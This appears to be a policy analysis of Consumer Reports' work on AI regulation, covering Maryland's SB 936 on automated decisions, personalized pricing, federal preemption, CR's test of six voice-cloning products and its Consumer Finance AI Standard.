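| Covers AI "specifically intended" to make a decision or be a substantial factor in it | A developer could avoid the law by marketing its tool as an aid to human decision-makers | Cover AI that does either of these things "when deployed" |
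| Exempts procedural and preparatory tasks, among others | Companies could claim that scoring résumés or tenants was only preparation | Delete four exemptions |
| Covers the provision or denial of jobs, housing, loans and other services | High costs or bad terms can shut people out as effectively as a refusal | Add "cost or terms" |
| Allows no appeal where one is "not in the best interest of the consumer" | Consumers can judge their own interests better than companies can | Refuse appeals only if they would risk the consumer's life or safety |
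| Presumes that a system complies if it conforms to a federal risk management framework | A company could accept a high risk of bias and still conform | Delete the presumption |
| Requires "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination | The duty could conflict with existing civil rights law and weaken it | Delete the duty of care |

The framework in the fifth row comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It helps organizations manage risk but lets them decide how much risk to accept. Under SB 936, a deployer whose system conformed to the framework would also have been presumed to meet the requirements on notices, explanations and appeals.

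CR warned that a company could escape the law by assigning employees to rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. This argument doesn't fit the bill's text so well. Under the bill, a tool was a substantial factor if it was the principal basis for a decision *or* was "capable of altering the outcome." The second test has no exception for human review, and it closely matches what Gedye and Scherer had asked for in Politico. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology executives, asked the committee to change that "or" to "and." A tool would then have had to meet both tests to count as a substantial factor, and human review could have exempted it, as CR feared.

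### The dispute over the duty of care

CR opposed the duty of care, which was meant to prevent discrimination, for three reasons. A standard of reasonable care suggests that discrimination by software is less serious than other discrimination, which the law prohibits outright. It could also confuse juries, because an employer with a biased hiring tool might show that it had taken reasonable care under the AI law and still have violated employment discrimination law. CR also worried that judges might read the weaker standard into older civil rights laws.

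CDT, usually CR's ally on these bills, disagreed. Null (2025), in *Testimony of Eric Null*, supported the duty because it would make developers act against discrimination before anyone was harmed. CR was right that a second standard could help defendants, but existing discrimination law is often invoked only after someone suspects a problem. Lawmakers could have met much of CR's objection by keeping the duty and adding a clause that compliance with it was no defense under any other law.

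Null also found a gap that Gedye did not mention in her letter. The bill listed employment among the decisions it covered, but its definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context. On that reading, it would not have protected job applicants.

The right to sue was also narrow. A consumer could go to court only after filing a discrimination complaint with an agency and waiting 180 days. The renter with someone else's eviction record could have corrected the record and appealed, but she could not have sued, because the mix-up did not involve discrimination.

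### Industry's objections and the end of the bill

TechNet opposed the bill in *SB 936 (Hester)* (2025). It said the right to sue would lead to frivolous lawsuits and wanted the committee to remove it, along with the attorney general's power to write rules. It also wanted every company to get 90 days to fix a violation. The bill let the attorney general decide whether to offer a company 45 days.

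TechNet's main objection to the disclosure provisions was to a requirement to publish the system's logic, key parameters and latest impact assessment results on a website. TechNet said this would confuse consumers, reveal trade secrets and help foreign competitors. The trade secret objection had some basis, because the bill protected developers' trade secrets but not deployers'. That was a reason to extend the protection to deployers, but TechNet asked to remove the whole requirement. TechNet and CR partly agreed on discrimination. TechNet wanted the bill to define algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing law, and CR did not want a separate standard either.

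Other businesses were divided. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Bill 936* (2025) called the disclosure requirements burdensome. The Maryland Tech Council, the state's largest association of technology companies, supported the bill with amendments in its own *Senate Bill 936* (2025). The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025) lists the same official position for CR, so the label reveals little about what a witness wanted.

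SB 936 never got past its first reading in the Senate Finance Committee, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2025). Legislators instead passed House Bill 956, which set up a working group to study AI. TechNet had called such a group "the best first step." CR joined a coalition that objected to the proposed membership, which was almost entirely business representatives, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Leads Coalition Urging Inclusion of Labor, Civil Rights, and Consumer Protection* (2025). Governor Wes Moore signed House Bill 956 on April 22, 2025, according to Stateside's *2025 State Legislative Session Takeaways* (2025).

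### What CR has drafted

CR published a model bill on privacy in 2021 and has written another on location data, but it does not appear to have published one on automated decisions. Instead it has given legislators a list of things to look for, such as direct notice, impact assessments, a right to human review and broad definitions. A lawmaker can use the list to judge a bill but would still have to write the definitions and exemptions, which the disputes in Maryland were largely about.

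CR's involvement has varied from bill to bill. It drafted the model privacy legislation. In Maryland it testified for a senator's bill and backed her amendments, and in Virginia it opposed a bill but said what would change its position. This involvement does not make CR the author of the state AI bills, even where their text overlaps with its demands.

Three advocacy groups other than CR wrote the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model for state legislators, and it is unclear whether CR endorsed it. Companies also write model bills. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found chatbot bills in six states that closely resembled an Oregon law but added exceptions to protect AI companies from liability. Google had intervened on at least three of the bills.

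### Personalized pricing

In 2026 CR also worked on personalized pricing, often called surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set the price or discount it offers an individual. A grocer might consider a shopper's income, family size or searches, or whether she lives near a competing store. According to Gedye and Scherer, states considered about 13 bills on the practice in 2025, up from two in 2024, and passed one.

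Consumer Reports testified in February 2026 on a Maryland bill, proposed by Moore, that applied mainly to large grocery retailers. It supported the bill with amendments, as it had SB 936. This time a law passed, but CR was dissatisfied with it. According to Consumer Reports, the Maryland Retail Alliance dropped its strong opposition after legislators added several exemptions. When Moore signed the Protection from Predatory Pricing Act, Gedye told Consumer Reports that it had too many "industry-friendly loopholes" and weak enforcement. The act, which took effect on October 1, made Maryland the first state to try to ban personalized grocery prices.

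CR also supported a city bill in Seattle against personalized pricing. A complete ban could cost some shoppers money, because a store may use personal data to offer a discount to someone who would not otherwise buy. Gedye and Scherer advise legislators to combine a prohibition with disclosure rules for discounts and reasonable exemptions for insurance and credit.

### Federal preemption

Congress could override all of these state laws. In May 2025 a House committee approved language in a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Consumer Reports opposed it. Gedye said that Congress had "long abdicated its responsibility" to address new harms to consumers and would now stop the states from doing so. Her examples of state measures included laws against intimate deepfakes, protections for AI whistleblowers and bias assessments for high-risk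 decision systems. Consumer Reports also objected that the committee had voted on the language before holding its hearing on AI legislation. The Senate removed the provision in July 2025 by a vote of 99–1.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that state laws impose costs far beyond each state's borders. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in *Don’t let the states derail America’s AI revolution* (2025) that nearly 900 AI measures were under consideration less than three months into the year, more than in all of 2024. It expected rising compliance costs and less innovation and investment. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, objected that a few large Democratic states could impose their preferences on the country. TechNet told Maryland's senators that it would seek a federal framework with the same rules for all Americans.

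Counting bills overstates the burden, since most never become law. Still, a small company that sells hiring software nationwide would struggle to comply with a dozen different definitions of a consequential decision. A federal law could solve that problem and protect consumers too, but the 2025 House language would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

CR has not rejected national legislation in principle. In *Unclear Protections in the American Privacy Rights Act Not Worth Broad Preemption*, which discusses a federal privacy bill, Brookman (2024) said he had wanted a strong national law for years but feared that a weak one would undo the states' progress and stop them from improving their laws. Much therefore depends on whether Congress would let states go beyond the federal standard.

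President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but a warning does not preempt state law. Six months later, Fortune (2026) reported that Congress had stalled while states were increasingly passing AI laws. The new laws were narrower than earlier proposals, and legislators had backed away from trying to hold developers responsible for bias.

Congress does not appear to have passed a general preemption law since then. Colorado was still writing rules for its new act in October 2026, and the administration has used xAI's lawsuit and the FTC's proposed statement to challenge the state. As of early December 2026, state AI laws therefore remain in effect unless a court blocks them or, as in Colorado, pauses their enforcement.

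## Deceptive AI and financial products: the voice-cloning study and the finance standard

Besides the state bills, which mostly concern software that makes decisions about people, CR has made proposals about AI that deceives them. It wants companies to label AI-generated content that could mislead, and lawmakers to ban certain deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). CR also says companies should have evidence for advertising claims about what their AI can do, and that companies selling AI tools should be held responsible for misuse they could have foreseen.

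Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, told a Senate subcommittee that more than half of states had already banned using AI to make pornographic deepfakes of people without their consent. California requires generative AI products to offer a detection tool and to embed invisible identifiers in what they produce. Labels do little against a scammer on the phone, however, because the victim has no chance to check for them. This is partly why CR has concentrated on the companies that make the tools. Brookman testified that scammers mostly use free or cheap commercial tools and seldom build their own.

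### The test of six voice-cloning products

A voice-cloning product makes an artificial copy of someone's voice from a short recording. People use these products to edit audio, dub films and narrate text. Scammers use them to pose as a relative who has had an accident or landed in jail and needs money immediately. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) recounts how Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, heard what he took for his son in tears and nearly wired money before his real son called.

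CR collected similar stories from consumers in February 2024, including one from a person with over 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence who was fooled by a caller posing as a nephew. The voices convinced people, but it is unclear whether AI produced them, since nobody analyzed the calls and this kind of scam is older than voice cloning.

In March 2025 CR published Gedye's study of six products, chosen because they were free or cheap and had a range of safeguards. With each one, researchers tried to clone a CR employee's voice from publicly available audio. According to Brookman, they succeeded easily with four.

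| Product | Required for an account | Proof of the speaker's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Speechify | Name, email or both | Checked box or similar statement by the user |
| Lovo | Name, email or both | Checked box or similar statement by the user |
| PlayHT | Name, email or both | Checked box or similar statement by the user |
| ElevenLabs | More than a name and email | Checked box or similar statement by the user |
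| Descript | Name, email or both | Recording of a specific consent statement |
| Resemble AI | More than a name and email | Spoken phrase, recorded live |

CR faulted the first four companies in the table because they had no technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed or to limit users to their own voices. CR's summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, described this as a failure to take basic steps.

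Brookman grouped Resemble AI with Descript as companies that made misuse harder, but NBC Miami reported that CR's researchers easily got past Resemble AI's check and that only Descript had a somewhat effective safeguard. Counting four poor products and two good ones may therefore overstate how well the industry prevents misuse.

CR chose the six products for their variety, so its findings can't be used to estimate what share of the market lacks safeguards. It also did not measure how often criminals use the products. But Descript was selling voice cloning with a real consent check, so its competitors would struggle to argue that such a check is impractical.

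### The safeguards CR recommended

CR made seven recommendations after consulting computer scientists and experts in digital media forensics. Companies should confirm the speaker's consent, for example by requiring a recording of a unique script. They should collect credit card details as well as names and emails, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer. They should watermark the audio they generate and offer a tool that recognizes it. They should block unauthorized clones of celebrities and politicians, as well as text containing phrases common in scams. CR also suggested that companies consider supervising the cloning themselves instead of selling a do-it-yourself product.

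A consent check is the most useful of these safeguards for ordinary people because it can prevent a clone from being made. Watermarks and payment records help investigators after a victim has lost money. Blocking phrases might prevent some fraud but would also hinder honest users, such as a screenwriter whose character begs for bail money.

ElevenLabs, whose software a political consultant used to fake Joe Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters, responded by listing its safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *Hi mom its me voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection*, they include customer screening and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. The block does not protect private individuals, whose voices scammers can clone from social media posts. The company also said it was attaching signed data about the origin of its audio.

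### Does existing law already require safeguards?

CR argues that selling these products with so little protection may already be illegal under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Two of these conditions seem easy to meet. The person who gets the call and the person whose voice the scammer copied may never have heard of the product, and so cannot avoid it. Voice cloning has real benefits, but the relevant comparison is between a product with a consent check and the same product without one. Dubbing and narration could mostly continue with the check, since an actor who has agreed to the work can read out a sentence.

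Injury is harder to prove because the FTC would need evidence that a particular company's missing safeguard caused losses or was likely to. Americans lost nearly $3 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, but that figure covers all impostor scams, including those that didn't use AI.

Brookman relied on earlier cases in which the FTC held companies responsible for what others did with their products. In the closest case, the FTC successfully sued QChex, which let customers create checks on any bank account number without reasonable safeguards to ensure they controlled the account. A voice-cloning company that doesn't check whose voice it is copying makes much the same omission, although a forged check takes money more directly than a cloned voice does. Brookman stressed that companies are not strictly liable. They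 need only take measures that cost less than the harm they prevent, and must do more if their product is especially dangerous or likely to attract criminals.

CR also pointed to the FTC's September 2024 complaint against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate unlimited customer reviews, with invented details, from very little input. CR supported the proposed settlement and argued that the only reasonable use for such a product was fraud. But in December 2025 the FTC reopened the case and set its order aside, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

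Rytr was always the weaker comparison, because CR itself accepts that voice cloning has many honest uses. QChex fits better, since writing checks is also legitimate and the problem was the missing safeguard. Still, the Rytr reversal is a bad sign for CR's argument, because it suggests that the FTC's current leadership is reluctant to hold AI companies responsible for what their customers might do.

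Even a successful case might achieve little. Brookman told the senators that the FTC cannot get civil penalties for most violations of Section 5, and that in 2021 the Supreme Court restricted its power to recover victims' money. The agency had 1,221 employees to handle both competition and consumer protection.

### Open-source tools

Anyone can download open-source voice-cloning software and run it without going through a company, so a determined scammer could avoid every safeguard on CR's list. Claburn reported in The Register that Gedye acknowledged such software complicates matters but still thought it worthwhile to push American companies to do better.

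Her reply is reasonable if many scammers lack the skill or patience to set up their own software. A website that does the work in a few minutes lets more people commit the fraud. But nobody has measured how many scammers would give up if the easy products became harder to misuse, and the benefit of CR's safeguards depends largely on that number.

### The petition and the complaint against Speechify

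After the study, CR delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures to the FTC. CR asked the agency to investigate voice-cloning companies under Section 5 and to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. It also asked state attorneys general to use their states' laws.

The Consumer Federation of America took this further on July 27, 2026, when it filed a complaint about Speechify with the FTC and the attorneys general. Students at UCLA's law school prepared the complaint, which alleges that Speechify lets people create realistic voice clones from a few seconds of audio with almost no protection against fraud (Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

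By then Speechify was asking users to read out a script as well as check a box, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). The complaint alleges that the script requirement doesn't work and that presenting it as a real protection is deceptive. A deception claim has an advantage over CR's unfairness argument because it rests on what the company led people to believe about its own product. The complaint also argues that Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for their users' content, does not protect a company whose software creates the audio.

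No regulator appears to have taken public action against any of the six companies over the practices CR described. State attorneys general may be more likely to act than the FTC, since the FTC's decision on Rytr doesn't bind them and several states have newer laws on digital forgery.

### From the Treasury letter to a standard for finance

In consumer finance CR has tried a different approach. Besides asking regulators to act, it has written its own criteria for judging products.

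In its *Comment Letter on Treasury RFI on AI in the Financial Sector* (2024), Consumer Reports told the US Treasury that AI could extend credit to people with short credit histories, but could also reinforce bias or direct predatory products at vulnerable customers. It asked that companies disclose when they use AI, explain the resulting decisions, allow appeals to a human and search for less discriminatory models. Its memo to state regulators, *Key Actions State Financial Regulators Can Take to Promote Responsible Use* (April 2025), urged them to make lenders take active steps against algorithmic discrimination.

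A year later CR published a survey of existing rules and evaluation methods. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) identifies its author as Delicia Hand, who leads CR's work on digital marketplaces. She organized the survey around 12 qualities, such as accuracy, fairness and redress. Consumer Reports' *Mapping the Accountability Gap in AI-Powered Financial Services* described these qualities as the basis of a coming standard.

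In June 2026, Consumer Reports published *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, a white paper addressed mainly to policymakers. It sets out what companies that use AI in finance owe their customers in five areas: accurate information, fair treatment, consumer control, accountability, and responsibility for wider effects such as outages at shared suppliers. The Consumer Finance AI Standard, also published in 2026, applies similar ideas to individual products. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation helped fund both.

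Parts of the white paper were out of date when it appeared. It says Colorado's AI act requires impact assessments, but the legislature had dropped that requirement in May. It also asks federal bank regulators to confirm that their guidance on model risk covers generative AI. According to Hand's *Test AI, Against What?*, those regulators had replaced that guidance in April with new guidance that excludes generative AI.

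### The survey of 4,073 adults

The white paper's main evidence is Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), a nationally representative survey from September and October 2025. In it, 57% of respondents said current laws don't adequately protect them from the risks of AI in finance, and 77% thought consumers should have the right to opt out of AI-based decisions. If an AI system refused them a loan, 63% would want a list of all the factors and how much each one mattered.

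Fifty-nine percent of people were comfortable with AI detecting fraud on their accounts, but only 18% were comfortable with AI approving or denying mortgages. Just 15% would be comfortable with an AI agent (software that acts on its own for the user) deciding to apply for credit on their behalf.

These answers are good evidence of what people want, but CR relies on them too heavily when it calls the public's distrust an accurate reading of the situation. Few respondents can know what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires, so their opinions are weak evidence of whether the law works. Reported experiences were also less negative than expectations. Among people who had encountered automated credit decisions, 37% reported a generally positive experience and 34% a negative one. For chatbots, the figures were 36% and 42%.

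### What the standard measures

The standard has nine principles, each with criteria and evaluation procedures. Consumer Reports says it drew on its earlier tests of payment services, banking apps, crypto exchanges and investment platforms. It also consulted academics, current and former regulators, nonprofits and financial companies.

Several of Consumer Reports' principles turn the requests in the Treasury letter into product criteria. Principle 3, on transparency, requires a product involved in a credit refusal to give specific reasons that the customer can act on. Principle 6, on consumer control, requires meaningful remediation for customers harmed by an AI-driven decision, including corrected records and money back for losses the AI caused.

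Other parts go well beyond the letter. An AI agent may act only with explicit permission that is limited in scope and expires, and the customer must be able to see a log of the agent's actions and stop them. The principle on honesty covers sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. A duty of loyalty makes the customer's financial interest the product's main objective.

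To measure fairness, Consumer Reports' *Principle 8* calls for tests with invented customers who have the same finances but belong to different groups. Suppose a tester runs 200 conversations for each of two groups, and the app mentions the right to dispute an error in 180 conversations with the first group and 150 with the second. If the app treated both groups alike, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

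CR presents this test as a way to find disparate impact, but it is better at finding unequal treatment of similar customers. Much disparate impact arises because a neutral factor, such as length of credit history, differs between groups, and a test that holds such factors constant will miss it. CR partly covers this gap by also requiring companies to look for stand-ins for race or sex and to pursue less discriminatory alternatives.

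Many criteria are less precise. For example, a tester would need further rules to decide whether praise is "gratuitously positive." Other criteria, such as those on audit trails and internal impact assessments, require access that an outsider doesn't have. An anonymous customer can learn what an app says after a refusal, but not what records the bank keeps, and CR prefers to test anonymously. Hand writes that its staff buy cars at retail without telling the dealer, and likewise open and fund financial accounts to see what happens.

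### A refused car loan

Hand's example suits that kind of test. A woman applies for a car loan in her bank's app, and the bank refuses her within seconds, giving only her "credit profile" as the reason. She then looks elsewhere for a loan, on worse terms.

One criterion in Consumer Reports' *Principle 9*, which CR calls the duty of vigor, applies when a customer shows such a notice to an AI assistant in the app. The assistant must tell her in plain language whether the reasons are specific or too vague, and present any gap as something she can pursue.

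To check this, a tester could give the assistant the notice and ask what it means. An assistant that only explained what a credit profile is, or suggested a more expensive loan, would fail. To pass, it would have to point out that the notice doesn't identify which part of her profile counted against her. Related criteria would require it to tell her how to challenge the decision and, if she asked, to draft the challenge but not send it until she agreed. It must not accuse the bank of breaking the law. The tester could then repeat the exercise with a notice that gave proper reasons, such as two late payments in the past year, to check that the assistant doesn't call every notice vague.

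An outsider can run the test at little cost. It also exposes the main difficulty with the duty of vigor: the bank would have to pay for software that helps customers dispute its own decisions. Hand concedes that firms rarely gain when their customers push back. She expects this to change once people have AI agents that read every notice and compare every offer, because disloyal products will then lose business. Her forecast may be right, but more disputes would also cost lenders money, including disputes over refusals that were correct.

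### What a voluntary standard can do

CR has not named any company it has tested against the standard or any that has agreed to follow it. Hand says only that CR is working with labs and financial institutions. According to the white paper, Chime, Cash App and Varo demonstrate elements of an older CR framework for digital finance, which is not the same as meeting the new standard.

A voluntary standard still has advantages over a statute. CR could write it without winning a vote or bargaining with the companies it covers. It applies to products in every state, Congress cannot preempt it, and CR can revise it when products change. It can also go further than the law. After the CFPB removed the effects test from its lending rules, CR kept outcome testing in the standard, and no statute is likely to require a bank's chatbot to coach customers through a complaint. If CR publishes ratings, shoppers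 can compare products on qualities they cannot see themselves. *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* contrasts this with banks' own model checks, which assess whether a model is safe for the institution.

But the woman who was refused a loan cannot make the bank adopt the standard or sue under it, and no regulator will fine a bank for ignoring it. If a company falsely advertised that it met the standard, the ban on deceptive practices might apply, but a company can avoid that risk by not making the claim. Companies with the worst products have the least reason to adopt the standard voluntarily. A statute can bind them, require them to keep records and open them to investigators, and provide compensation for victims.

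Bias testing shows most clearly why CR needs both a voluntary standard and a law. In a note to Principle 8, CR warns that a lender that finds a stand-in for race in its model and leaves it there strengthens the case that it discriminated intentionally. CR intends this as a reason to fix the problem, and argues that a company that never tests cannot claim to know that its system is fair. But a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to test, and a law requiring every lender to test would remove that option. CR accepts the general point in the white paper, which says that voluntary adoption "cannot substitute for regulatory requirements."
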